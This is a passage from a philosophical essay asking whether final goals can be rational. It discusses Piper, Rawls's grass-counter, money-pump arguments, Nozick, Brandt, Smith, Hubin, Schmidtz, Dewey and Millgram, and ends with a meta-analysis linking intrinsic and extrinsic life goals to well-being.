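Piper argues that passages like this do not show that Hume had an account of which final ends are rational, as some of his readers have thought. The shared standard comes from calmer feelings and common interests, which Hume did not regard as products of reason. Our feelings do follow regular laws, but a regular connection between them and the things people pursue does not make those things rational to pursue. Litmus paper reliably changes colour in acid, and that doesn't make the colour or the acid rational. For Hume, the only limit on what we can adopt as an end is what we can be moved to seek.

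### The man who counts grass

Piper thinks this is a serious defect in the view, but not in her reading of Hume. The model of reason she finds in him is a version of instrumentalism that requires only efficiency. She describes three people who would pass its test. One, an example from John Rawls, wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. Another is the billionaire Howard Hughes, who in his last years lay drugged in a dark, sealed room, watching old films and accumulating land and money. The third spends his evenings howling at the moon. If they are efficient, what they do is rational by default under this model, which can't explain why their ends seem irrational.

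Miles's partial explanation is that we are comparing these ends with our own. It works less well for Hughes than for the stamp machine, because Hughes was human and presumably once wanted some of the things most people want. If he still wanted any of them, his way of life was foolish relative to those wants. The man who counts grass is a harder case, because we can suppose that he wants nothing else, feels no regret and counts very well.

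A defender of the model can say that it applies only to his method of counting, which is rational, and not to his goal. This answers the charge that his goal is rational under the model, but it doesn't explain why the goal seems irrational. The defender may have to say that it seems irrational only because it is unusual. That isn't absurd, since people who spend their weekends watching for rare birds must look strange to those who don't care about birds.

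Piper also thinks the model undermines a common way of defending moral theories. Several philosophers, including Rawls and David Gauthier, have tried to show that a rational person would choose their theory because it would help her achieve her ends, whatever they were. Piper replies that if the theory serves everyone's ends, it serves immoral ends too, so its usefulness can't be a moral argument for it. If the philosopher restricts the argument to people who are already benevolent, it becomes a moral argument but is no longer objective.

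In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter from a later book, Piper argues that Frankfurt's higher-order desires don't solve the problem, for much the same reason Watson gave. She adds that without a stopping point that doesn't depend on desire, it is hard to see how anyone could decide with moral conviction what to do. Since people sometimes do, she suspects that Hume's picture of the mind is wrong. A follower of Hume can answer that conviction is itself a feeling, which may end a person's doubts, even those of the man who counts grass, without showing that the person's goal is worth having.

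## Can a final goal fail by the agent's own standards?

Few people are like the man who counts grass, who wants nothing else and has no doubts. Most of us want many things at once and are wrong about some of the facts. So a critic can fault someone's final goals without asking him to accept anyone else's values. She can ask whether his goals and preferences are consistent with each other, and whether he would still want the same things if he knew more about them.

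### Goals that conflict

A person can reasonably pursue two goals that can't both be achieved. In "Two Faces of Intention" (1984), the philosopher Michael Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target to hit, but the games are linked so that he can't hit both, and he knows this. He should still shoot at both targets, because that makes him more likely to hit one. Bratman thinks he wouldn't intend to hit either target in this case, because a person's intentions should fit into a plan that could succeed.

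The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that coherence requirements are weaker for goals than for intentions. For example, a person may believe that she will arrive on time only if she steals her neighbour's car, which she refuses to do, but think there is a very small chance that she could make it by bicycle. Perhaps she can't rationally intend to arrive on time, but she can still have that as a goal.

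A single goal can also be impossible. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, considers someone who wants to prove a theorem that, unknown to anyone, is unprovable. Given what she believes, she has a reason to try. But if we correct her beliefs, her desire gives her no reason to act, because nothing she could do would help prove the theorem. Her final goal fails without any appeal to outside values, but only because she can't reach it.

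### Preferences that run in a circle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump (A) to two (B), two to three (C), and three to one.

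Suppose she has cup A and would pay a penny to swap any cup for one she prefers. A waiter offers her C in exchange for A and a penny, and she accepts. She then pays a second penny to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She now has cup A again and is three pence poorer, and the waiter can start over. Philosophers call this a money pump.

The usual objection is that she would see where the trades were leading and refuse the first one. This is nearly right. Suppose she knows that the waiter will make at most these three offers and will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can work backwards:

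- At the third offer, she would have B and would pay to get A.
- Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and 3 pence poorer. She would rather keep C, having paid only 1 penny, so she would refuse.
- Accepting the first offer would therefore leave her with C for a penny, which she prefers to A.

So she should accept the first trade and refuse the second. She ends up with a cup she likes better than the one she had, and the waiter has not exploited her. He might do better if she didn't know what was coming, but that would prove little, since anyone can lose money to someone who knows more.

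In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz found a money pump that works even on agents who plan by reasoning backwards from their last choice, because the exploiter keeps offering trades. But the agent then has to predict what she would do after an irrational choice, and the argument assumes that she would trust herself to be rational again. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object to that assumption and offer a pump that needs only a weaker assumption.

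In the version that Gustafsson uses in 2022, the Upfront Money Pump, the payment comes first. The woman has cup A, and the waiter tells her everything he is going to do:

1. She can pay a penny to keep A, and he will leave.
2. If she refuses, he will offer her B in exchange for A. If she accepts, he will leave.
3. If she refuses again, he will offer her C in exchange for A. If she refuses this too, she keeps A and pays nothing.

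At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with C, so she would take B, which she prefers to C. Refusing the first offer would then leave her with B. She would rather pay a penny and keep A, so she pays, though she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Here the choice she ought to make at each step ends the trading, so she doesn't have to predict how she would behave after a mistake. Gustafsson shows this by contradiction. Suppose she could reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. She would take C there and would have known this at the second offer, so refusing B, which she prefers to C, was irrational. She therefore can't reach the third offer rationally, and a similar argument shows that she can't reach the second rationally either. If her preferences stay the same when every option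 improves by a penny, a longer series of offers can make her pay over $1,000,000 to keep A.

One could object that she was right to pay the penny because she couldn't rely on herself to refuse the later offers. Gustafsson agrees that her first choice seems rational, but he is criticizing the preferences that made her unable to rely on herself. She could also avoid paying by resolving to refuse all three offers and sticking to it, but at the third offer she would have to turn down a cup she prefers merely because she had planned to. Gustafsson assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still open.

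Another way out is to describe the outcomes more finely. She might say that paying for a cup she could have kept for free is worse than simply having that cup and a penny less, so much worse that she would prefer B. Gustafsson replies that if we allow any distinction like this, every sequence of choices counts as rational. He treats two outcomes as the same if a rational person must be indifferent between them, and he argues that she must be indifferent here.

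John Broome saw that this causes trouble for followers of Hume. In "Can a Humean Be Moderate?" (1993), he describes a man named Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly.

Maurice's preferences seem to run in a circle, but he can reply that staying at home out of fear is different from staying at home to avoid the museums. To decide whether he is incoherent, we have to decide whether it is reasonable to care about that difference. It seems reasonable, but this judgement doesn't come from his preferences, so even the coherence test depends on a small assumption about what a rational person may care about.

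If we accept that assumption, the money pump shows that something is wrong with the coffee drinker's three preferences taken together, but not that any one of them is wrong. She could break the circle by reversing any one of them, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another. Any ranking of the cups that doesn't run in a circle avoids the money pump.

A machine whose only goal is to intercept balls can hardly fail a test of whether its preferences are coherent. If it ranks outcomes by the number of balls it intercepts, it prefers ten to nine and nine to eight, and never eight to ten. The man who counts grass passes for the same reason. People who care about many things, like taste, health and money, have far more ways to be incoherent, so the test is hardest to pass for agents whose goals most of us would readily understand.

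### Nozick's conditions

Robert Nozick thought that rationality requires more of preferences than this. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he proposes 23 conditions on rational preferences, including the standard ones that rule out circles and several that go further.

One of them is what Nozick calls rational integration. A person lacks it if she desires something and also desires not to desire it, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. Keith Stanovich, in *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008), points out that being able to examine one's desires this way is different from having a motive to do it. A clever person might never ask whether she wants to have the desires she has. If she does find a conflict, she could remove it by losing the desire or by ceasing to mind it.

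Nozick also asks whether someone can rationally prefer one thing to another for no reason at all. As Pacuit (2010), in *Rationality*, sets out his answer, a person who prefers x to y must meet at least one of three conditions:

- She would switch to preferring y in return for a small gain.
- She has a reason to prefer x to y.
- She has a reason to want to have that preference.

Suppose someone offers the man who counts grass a small sum to start preferring pebbles. If he would agree, his preference for grass is only a harmless whim. If he refuses, he needs a reason, and he will probably say that he enjoys counting grass but not pebbles. If that counts as a reason, the same answer would justify almost any wholehearted preference. Otherwise, Hume's man may also lack a reason for his aversion to pain, since all he can say is that it hurts.

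Other conditions in Pacuit's selection concern what the agent believes. A rational person doesn't have desires that she knows are impossible to fulfil, or a goal that she knows she has no feasible way of reaching. If the ball-catching machine knew that a ball had rolled out of reach for good and still had the goal of intercepting it, that goal would be irrational. Its general goal of intercepting balls would still meet these conditions.

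Nozick comes closest to ruling out a final goal by its content when he considers what an agent needs in order to make choices. He thinks a rational person prefers, other things being equal, to keep these preconditions, which include being alive. It would therefore be irrational to prefer, for no reason, to be dead. This is persuasive for anyone who has other preferences to act on, but it is less clear why an agent that wanted only to be dead should value its ability to make further choices.

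Nozick also requires a person's preferences to be in equilibrium with her beliefs about what caused them. Suppose a woman learns that she became a lawyer only because her father used to ignore her unless she was winning an argument. If she then stops wanting to be a lawyer, her desire was not in equilibrium with the truth about its origin. This requirement tests how she would respond to learning a fact, rather than whether the things she wants are coherent with each other.

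### Whether a desire would survive the facts

Richard Brandt made this kind of response the test of a rational desire in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly represents the relevant available information to himself, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time, without anyone telling him what is good. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would disappear. Hubin gives the example of someone who wants children and vividly imagines the dirty nappies, sleepless nights and squabbles.

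Brandt thought many ordinary desires would fail. Some depend on false beliefs, and others come from a few untypical experiences or from deprivation early in life. A man who grew up poor may crave money long after he has enough, and he might crave it less if he repeatedly pictured how little another million would change his days.

Rawls has a similar test in *A Theory of Justice*. A plan of life is rational if the person would choose it with "deliberative rationality", that is, after carefully considering, in light of all the relevant facts, what carrying out different plans would be like and which would best fulfil her more fundamental desires. Rawls thinks a sensible person stops deliberating when further thought is no longer worth the effort.

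The man who counts grass comes from this part of Rawls's book. His only pleasure is counting the blades in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. He is otherwise intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls says we would naturally look for another explanation. Perhaps the man developed an aversion to company when he was young and counts grass to avoid people. But if he really enjoys this and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him and that a rational plan for his life will centre on it.

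Rawls can explain why this surprises us. He thinks people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex, which is why someone who can play both chess and draughts will usually prefer chess. A mathematician who counts grass is an exception, though Rawls presents this tendency as a fact about human psychology, not a rule that a rational person must obey, so the man is unusual but not irrational.

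Piper complains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that followers of Hume can call ends like this pathological but can't connect the pathology with irrationality. Brandt and Rawls can make that connection in some cases. If the man counts grass to hide from people, and would lose interest once he understood that they weren't dangerous, his goal fails the test. But they can't make that connection if he simply likes counting grass.

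### Advice from a fully informed self

A fully informed person may want different things from someone who still has a lot to learn. A tourist who is lost in Lisbon has good reason to want a map, but a version of her who knew every street would not want one. Michael Smith therefore asks what a fully rational version of the agent would want the actual agent to do. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he uses Watson's example of a man who has just lost a humiliating game of squash. If the man were fully rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. In fact he is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he got that close, so his rational self would advise him to leave at once.

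Smith thinks that being fully rational involves knowing the facts and also trying to make one's desires more coherent and unified, by giving up some and acquiring others that help to justify the rest. He claims that when we say someone has a reason to do something, we imply that all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires about what to do in those circumstances. If they would not, there are no reasons of the kind we talk about.

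People could still have different hobbies, because Smith counts a person's tastes among their circumstances. A wine drinker and a beer drinker can agree that each has a reason to go to the bar that serves what he likes. Fully rational agents might similarly agree that someone who loves counting grass should count it. But if Smith is right about convergence, they might also agree that nobody should start a nuclear war. The madman's desire to start one would then fail a test that began with his own desires.

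As evidence that people would converge, Smith points out that moral argument has sometimes ended deep disagreements, such as those over slavery and women's rights. This is some evidence about human beings, who mostly grow up in families and feel sympathy for one another, but it is weak evidence about agents in general. The stamp-collecting machine might make its desires more unified by focusing even more on stamps. Smith could say that it would then not be fully rational, but he would need a reason other than its disagreement with us. David Sobel argued in "Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?" (1999) that Smith had not given good grounds to expect convergence.

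### Whether there is a fact about what she would want

All these tests assume that there is a fact about what a person would want if she knew everything relevant. J. David Velleman, in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988), objected that people can represent the same facts vividly in different ways, and that this may affect what they want. For example, a patient might picture either the ninety people in a hundred who survive an operation or the ten who die. Both pictures are accurate and can be vivid, but she may want the operation when she pictures the survivors and not when she pictures the deaths. If she looked at both, she might be swayed by whichever she saw last.

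Sobel's "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) questions whether a person can compare two lives properly, since this seems to require knowing what each is like from the inside. Part of what it is like to live in a sheltered Amish community may be never having known anything else. Someone who remembers living in a big city can't have that experience, and someone who has it can't compare it with city life. She might live one life, forget it, live the other, and then remember both, but it is doubtful that her memories would let her judge them fairly.

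Even if somebody could take in all this information, doing so might make her a very different person. Connie Rosati argues in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that what people notice and care about depends on their character, which full information could change. The actual person may then ask why she should do what her fully informed counterpart recommends. A shy woman's counterpart might have become bold and come to look down on quiet evenings, and it isn't obvious that the counterpart knows better than she does what is good for her.

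These objections are strongest against full information as a definition of what is good or rational. They are weaker against the ordinary practice of finding out more before deciding. If a girl who wants to be a vet spends a week at a vet's surgery and comes home wanting to do something else, she has probably learned something useful, even though she doesn't know what every possible life is like.

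### Whether failing the test matters

Hubin argues that even if we could find out which of a person's desires would survive, this would not show which of them she has reason to act on. He asks whether a basic desire, roughly a desire for a final goal, can be "rationally impotent", meaning that satisfying it would do nothing to make an action rational. He answers that it cannot, leaving aside desires that are logically impossible to satisfy.

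One of his examples is a man who wants tripe for dinner. If he repeatedly and vividly pictured where tripe comes from, he would lose his appetite. But that is because he is squeamish, which doesn't seem to give him any reason not to order the tripe. Hubin makes the same point about someone who wants to spend her life with a man but would stop wanting to if she knew every thought he had ever had. She will never know them all, so Hubin sees no reason for her to leave him.

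The tripe example is more convincing. If the man's hidden thoughts show that he despises her, she surely has a reason to leave. Hubin could explain this by saying that she wants someone who loves her, so staying would not give her what she wants. He gives a similar explanation for a woman who wants to buy shares that are about to crash. She would lose the desire if she knew about the crash, but her reason not to buy is that she wants to make money.

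Hubin concludes that the important question is whether a desire should survive vivid awareness of the facts, not whether it would. Such awareness might disturb someone's brain chemistry and destroy his ability to desire anything, which would hardly show that his desires had been irrational. Brandt tried to exclude effects like this by counting information as relevant to a desire only if its content affects that desire and it would not affect every desire in the same way. Hubin answers that thinking about Nazi atrocities could, because of their content, put him off his dinner and strengthen his desire to oppose fascism, so Brandt's test would count this information as relevant to his desire for dinner.

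Brandt says people have reason to care about his test because they prefer to have rational desires and because irrational ones tend to leave them worse off. But he admits that this will not move someone who cares about neither happiness nor avoiding inner conflict. Hubin takes this to mean that the reasons depend on desires the person already has.

A critic might give up on psychological tests and say that some desires make no sense. The philosopher Richard Norman, using an example from Anscombe, said that wanting just a saucer of mud is unintelligible unless the person can say what is desirable about it. Hubin names this person Scarlet and supposes that she wants to keep the mud with her always, for no further reason. We may be unable to sympathise with her, but we can see how picking up the saucer would satisfy her desire. She can give no further reason for wanting mud, but the same is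 true of the desire to avoid pain, which seems more sensible because nearly everybody has it.

Hubin accepts that some things may be desirable in themselves by a moral or aesthetic standard. But anyone can easily invent a standard that a given desire fails, so a critic has to show that rationality requires people to accept her standard. He adds that if there were one true standard of what is desirable, a desire that failed to meet it might be mistaken without being irrational, just as a person can reason well and still have a false belief.

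This is a good answer to someone who says that Scarlet has no reason at all to pick up the mud. It is a weaker answer to a critic who calls her goal stupid, because a goal can give an agent some reason to act and still be a poor thing to want. Hubin doesn't claim to have proved that no basic desire could be irrational. He thinks his view is plausible to begin with and that the three theories he examines give no grounds for rejecting it. He says that what matters is whether a desire should survive the facts, but he can explain what "should" means only when a more basic desire lies behind the one being judged.

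### Wanting to intercept balls for its own sake

For a person, this goal could fail a test of information. Suppose a retired goalkeeper spends every evening stopping shots from a machine in her garden. She may believe she loves stopping shots, when she actually loved the crowd and her teammates. If she thought clearly about those years, she might put the machine away and join a local team. Or she might find that she likes the dive and the feel of the ball in her gloves as much as ever. Then neither Brandt nor Rawls could fault her, provided her evenings in the garden didn't keep her from something she wanted more.

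Suppose we tell Wood's machine everything there is to know about balls, including that nobody needs these ones stopped. If its designer fixed its goal so that no information could alter it, the goal will survive. Brandt accepted this consequence for people. On his definition, a desire counts as rational if someone's early upbringing has fixed it so firmly that no reflection on the facts would remove it. By that standard, the machine's goal is more secure than the goalkeeper's, because she might change her mind. An equally fixed goal of bursting every ball the machine caught would also count as rational.

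## Can an agent reason about what to want for its own sake?

Suppose the retired goalkeeper realises that she misses the crowd rather than the shots, and puts the machine away. She has given up one goal without gaining another, and is left with free evenings and a vague wish to stay involved in football. Can she reason her way to something new to want for its own sake, or must she wait for a new desire to arise?

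Aristotle seems to say that an agent cannot reason about what to want for its own sake. In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he writes, in Ross's translation, "We deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They assume the end and consider how to attain it.

But "means" may be too narrow a translation. The Greek phrase is closer to "the things towards the ends", and in another version Aristotle concludes that choice is concerned with "what brings about ends". The Greek phrase may cover the parts of an end as well as its causes. A steady heartbeat, for example, is part of being healthy. If so, a doctor who asks what being healthy would mean for a ninety-year-old patient is deliberating in Aristotle's sense, and she is also deciding what to aim at.

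Or he may mean only that nobody questions an end while taking it for granted. The doctor assumes at work that she is there to heal people, but at eighteen she may have thought hard about whether to become a doctor. On this reading, the remark is true but doesn't cover her thinking at eighteen.

### Finding out what a vague goal amounts to

Aurel Kolnai reversed Aristotle's remark in the title of a 1962 paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends". In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan describes Kolnai as holding that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, working out which means would succeed is theoretical reasoning, like working out any other fact about the world.

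In "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975), David Wiggins described how a person might reason about ends. He thought that, outside technical matters, a person usually starts with a very vague description of what she wants, such as a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday. She can't look for means yet, because she doesn't know what would count as success. She first has to find a specification of her goal that is adequate and practicable. If she then has trouble finding the means, she may go back and look for a better specification.

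The goalkeeper could stay involved in football by watching matches, refereeing, writing match reports or coaching children. When she imagines each option, she expects to feel like an outsider if she only watches, and to be shouted at every Saturday if she referees. When she thinks of coaching young goalkeepers, she recognises it as the kind of involvement she was after, although it had not occurred to her before. For her, staying involved would consist of coaching, so coaching isn't a means to it in the way that taking a bus is a means of getting to the ground.

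Sylvan argues that philosophers often mistake this kind of reasoning for reasoning about means. Someone who wants to respect a housemate's privacy knocks and waits for an answer, because that is what respecting it means at that moment. In an example adapted from Henry Richardson, a diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that the only such dish is a salad, and thinks it would be very nice. She reasons from a general aim to a particular one, but she eats the salad for its own sake.

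In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) doubts that specification brings us to final goals. A person can deliberate about whether to run two miles without deliberating about whether to exercise, and about whether to wear a maroon tie without deliberating about whether to wear a suit. By the same argument, the goalkeeper has decided how to stay involved in football without deciding whether to stay involved.

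Schmidtz is right about exercise, because everyone knows roughly what counts as exercise before choosing a form of it. A goal like having a good life is different. Someone who decides, after much thought, that a good life for her would be a quiet one has changed what she is aiming at. But Schmidtz's point still limits what specification can do. Specification can narrow the goalkeeper's wish to stay involved in football, but it can't lead her to give up football and take up the cello. Nor does the vague goal determine which specification is best. The man who counts grass, for example, might say that he had been looking for an absorbing pastime and had found one.

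### Fitting a goal in with the others

*Rational Deliberation of Ends* argues that a person can avoid arbitrariness by making a goal more specific in the way that best fits all her other goals. Learning to perceive her situation well helps her notice which of those goals are at stake. Richardson (1994) takes a similar approach in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, arguing that we can determine our final goals rationally.

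Two clubs want the goalkeeper to coach. One has an under-eighteen team that trains four evenings a week and hopes to win its league. The other has an under-ten team that trains on Tuesdays. She also wants to spend several evenings a week with her frail father and to spare her knees, so the under-ten team suits her better.

She could also adjust the other goals. Perhaps she values the evenings with her father for the conversation, and he would enjoy coming to watch. She would then have specified that goal better too, and the older team might become possible again. Solving a crossword is similar because a new answer can show that an earlier one was wrong, and any answer can be revised.

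Fit has to mean more than the consistency a money pump tests for. Coaching, collecting stamps and learning Portuguese are all consistent with the goalkeeper's other goals, so consistency would not help her choose. Coaching fits better because it draws on what she knows and gives her something to talk about with her father.

However, fit depends on what the person already wants. If a cruel man wants to be feared at work and obeyed at home, a cruel hobby will fit those wants.

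### Adopting a goal in order to have one

Schmidtz thinks we can choose entirely new final goals, and that ordinary reasoning about means is enough to explain how. In his example, a teenager called Kate doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school, and in time pursues surgery for its own sake.

Her earlier goal was to acquire a goal. Schmidtz calls this a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by giving birth to other ends. Looking for a spouse or a subject to study is similar. He suggests that all such searches are part of a more general search for something to live for.

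Kate's reasons for choosing a goal can therefore differ from her reasons for pursuing it. Schmidtz says that he may have cultivated his love of writing partly because it would help him get a job at a research university. That doesn't mean he writes for the job now, or that he will lose interest when he retires. Similarly, the goalkeeper may take on the under-tens because she can't stand another empty evening, and a year later care about the children for their own sake.

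This is different from choosing an instrumental goal. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to carry on. But her goal of settling on a career ends once she has chosen one, and she still has a reason to be a surgeon.

We can compare possible goals by asking how much each would give the person to live for. Kate plays jazz guitar for its own sake, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it can't give her the sense of competence that surgery does. Bob, another of Schmidtz's characters, wants to be high on drugs and regards this as good in itself. He still has grounds to reject this goal, because being high would make him less able to pursue anything and less inclined to care about anything. It would also stop other people from depending on him, and being needed is one of the main things that make a person's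 efforts feel important.

We can even criticise someone who is completely satisfied. A chess grandmaster may find chess supremely important partly because his capacity to care about anything else is withering. He might have had more to live for if he had chosen differently. Schmidtz warns against being too sure of this, citing the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no wife, children, job or home but published around fifteen hundred papers.

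The man who counts grass may want nothing else, but if he ever tires of it, he will have nothing left to pursue. A more demanding pursuit that other people cared about might have given him more to live for. Still, he may be someone who would have got less from anything else.

Schmidtz thinks that when no option stands out, it can be rational to pick one and hope to grow into it, just as someone who needs a car is eventually better off buying one of several adequate cars than continuing to look.

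He claims only that final goals can be rational as choices, not that they are rational in themselves. A lonely man who joined a violent gang might find that it gave him comrades, challenges and a strong sense of purpose. By this measure, the man would have chosen quite well, as long as he avoided arrest.

### What a goal costs and what it is like

John Dewey thought philosophers were wrong to separate the value of an end from the value of its means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he retells a comic story by Charles Lamb about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down by accident with pigs inside. The owners scorch their fingers touching the pigs, put their fingers in their mouths and like the taste. From then on, whenever they want roast pork, they build a house, shut some pigs in it and burn it down.

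Dewey discusses Charles Lamb's story about people who burned down their houses to roast pigs. He says that if an end had its value independently of the means, there would be nothing absurd about this, since the owners wanted roast pork and got it. It seems absurd only when we consider what they did to get it and what else they could have done.

An instrumentalist can explain the absurdity more simply. The owners also want houses, or at least want to avoid building them needlessly, so an oven would serve their goals better. They make a mistake like that of Banfield's man with the rats. This explanation gives no reason to reject their goal of eating roast pork.

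Dewey is right about ends only if learning what it takes to reach an end can change whether people want it. Suppose nobody could build an oven, and a house took sixty days to build and roasted three days' worth of pork when burned down. The owners would be working twenty days for every day of roast dinners, and they would probably save roast pork for weddings or stop wanting it. Dewey believed that this happens all the time. People form what he called ends-in-view, provisional aims for dealing with some trouble or lack, and revise them as they find out what reaching them involves.

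The goalkeeper might start out wanting the under-tens to win their league. By November she sees that winning means leaving the weaker children on the bench, and two of them have stopped coming. She could look for a way to win that does the children less harm. But she may well conclude that winning the league was the wrong thing to want from a team of nine-year-olds, and aim instead at getting every child to play and improve.

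An instrumentalist will say that she already cared about the children and has now noticed that this goal outweighs winning. That is possible, but she may not have cared about the weaker players in particular until she saw them leave. In that case, seeing them leave did more than remind her of a goal she already had.

In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram argues that we learn what matters from experience, much as we learn matters of fact. A person tries something, finds it good or bad, and after enough cases draws a general conclusion. Pleasure and displeasure indicate whether what she is doing is worth doing. He thinks creatures like us need to learn this way because we keep running into situations that our existing desires have not prepared us for.

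One evening a frightened boy dives for the ball for the first time, and the goalkeeper is surprised by how pleased she is. The same thing happens with two other children. She concludes that helping frightened children become braver is worth doing, and when her knees give out she volunteers at a swimming pool. She would never have made that choice by specifying her wish to stay involved in football.

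Like other inductions, hers could be mistaken. She may have had an unusually likeable group of children. Pleasure can also be misleading, since a gambler enjoys the machine that is ruining him. Millgram can answer that further experience usually corrects such errors, as when the gambler comes to dread playing. This answer doesn't help with the man who counts grass, because if he always enjoys counting, his experience supports his goal.

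### Whether a higher goal is behind the choice after all

Someone who accepts the relative-judgement reply may say that all these philosophers rely on a higher goal without saying so. On this view, the goalkeeper judges coaching by her wish to stay involved in football, make her goals fit together, have something to live for, avoid waste or enjoy herself. If so, Wood was right that we judge a goal only by another that supersedes it.

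On specification, Sylvan answers that the more specific goal isn't a means to the general one. This is a good answer to an instrumentalist, but a goal can supersede a lower one that isn't a means to it, so the goalkeeper's wish to stay involved in football may still qualify. It is an odd standard, though, because until she had thought about coaching, her wish was too vague to settle whether coaching would satisfy it.

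A defender of Richardson's approach can say that fit is a standard, not a goal. A person who notices that two of her beliefs contradict each other gives one up because they can't both be true, and she doesn't need to have consistency as a goal to do so. Likewise, the goalkeeper can adjust her goals to fit one another without wanting coherence for its own sake. She judges coaching relative to her other goals, but none of them has to rank above it, so "supersedes" is the wrong word.

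Schmidtz is the most open to criticism here, because he explicitly explains the choice of one goal by another. A critic could say that if Kate became a surgeon to have something to live for, surgery is only a means to that. She has stopped looking for a career, but people never quite stop looking for things to live for, so she still has the higher goal.

He replies that a person can already have so much to live for that she should turn down a worthwhile new project. His more important reply is that the critic misunderstands devotion. If Kate's husband mattered to her only as someone to live for, she ought simply to look for a replacement when he died, as the woman running for the bus looks for a taxi when the bus is cancelled. She can't do that, because she came to love him in particular and someone else would not fill the gap he left.

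Schmidtz offers several versions of his model, which differ in how they justify looking for things to live for. In one, this goal is simply given. In another, it serves survival, because people with something to live for are more likely to stay alive. In the most ambitious version, survival in turn becomes a means to the goals the person has adopted, so every goal is justified in terms of another. He compares the original instinct to survive to a launching pad, which a rocket needs at the start and then leaves behind.

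This is a circle, like the kingdom that conquers land to feed its army, though it is better because it includes things that people want for their own sake. But the kingdom casts doubt on Schmidtz's further claim that justifying every link justifies the whole. If its soldiers came to love conquest for its own sake, and this kept them going, each link in their circle would have the same kind of justification as Kate's. Yet few people would accept that this settled whether the kingdom should keep conquering.

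Schmidtz therefore leaves Wood's claim largely intact, but he answers Miles's claim that terminal goals can't be stupid. A person may have had another goal when she adopted her terminal goal, such as finding a career she could stick with. Her choice may have been stupid relative to that other goal, even if her terminal goal now serves no higher one.

Dewey would reject the idea that goals form a hierarchy with a final goal at the top. He thought any end people reach becomes one of the conditions under which they act next, so they can always judge it by its consequences as well as by what they must give up for it. But the goalkeeper can judge that the sacrifice is too great only if she already cares about what she is giving up, or comes to care about it when she loses it.

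Millgram departs furthest from Wood. On his view, enjoyment may work like a fuel gauge. A driver who checks the gauge is interested in the fuel and doesn't want a high reading for its own sake. If so, the goalkeeper's pleasure isn't the higher goal, but it can show her that something is worth wanting even though that thing served none of her goals.

A follower of Hume will answer that she learned nothing from the pleasure, which merely caused a new desire. Both descriptions fit what she does at the pool, but they differ in what we can say if she later loses interest. Millgram can say that she may have been wrong about what was worth doing, while the follower of Hume can say only that she used to want it and now doesn't, unless the desire rested on a false belief. To decide between them, we would need to know whether there is anything for pleasure to be evidence of.

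### Goals that seem to repay pursuit

If one person can learn from experience which goals are worth the effort, we might learn more from the experience of many people. The largest body of evidence comes from psychological research on self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships. Its supporters call personal growth, relationships, helping the community and health "intrinsic" goals, and wealth, fame and image "extrinsic" ones. These terms describe what a person wants, not whether she wants it for its own sake, so wealth is an "extrinsic" goal even for a miser who has it as a final goal.

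Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues (2022) pooled 1,808 results from 105 studies with 70,110 participants in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream*. They registered their design in advance and included only studies that used the Aspiration Index, a questionnaire on which people rate life goals, usually by importance. The studies also had to measure well-being, such as life satisfaction, or ill-being, such as depression and anxiety.

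The results are correlations, which run from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship:

| Goals | How the studies scored them | Well-being | Ill-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | All methods together | +0.24 (95 studies) | −0.11 (44 studies) |
| Extrinsic | Simple average | +0.07 (67 studies) | +0.07 (31 studies) |
| Extrinsic | Relative to all the person's goals | −0.22 (14 studies) | +0.23 (7 studies) |

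A correlation of 0.24 is typical for psychology but not large. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58 in every 100 people who score above average on intrinsic goals also score above average on well-being, compared with 50 if there were no link.

Merely caring about extrinsic goals such as money or fame has little connection with well-being. The association is negative only when people prioritize those goals over others. Bradshaw and colleagues measure this priority by subtracting a person's average rating for all goals from her average for extrinsic goals. In their example, someone's ratings average 6 for extrinsic goals, 3.5 for intrinsic goals and 4.57 overall, so her relative score for extrinsic goals is 6 − 4.57 = 1.43.

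This score is harder to interpret than it looks. With three extrinsic goals averaging E and four intrinsic goals averaging I, it is

E − (3E + 4I)/7 = 4(E − I)/7

The score therefore depends only on the gap between the two averages. If the woman's intrinsic goals had also averaged 6, her score would have been 0. It would then have risen to 1.43 if she had come to care less about her friends and her health, without wanting any more money. So we can't tell from the result for extrinsic goals as a group whether it is bad for people to care about wealth and fame or to care too little about other things.

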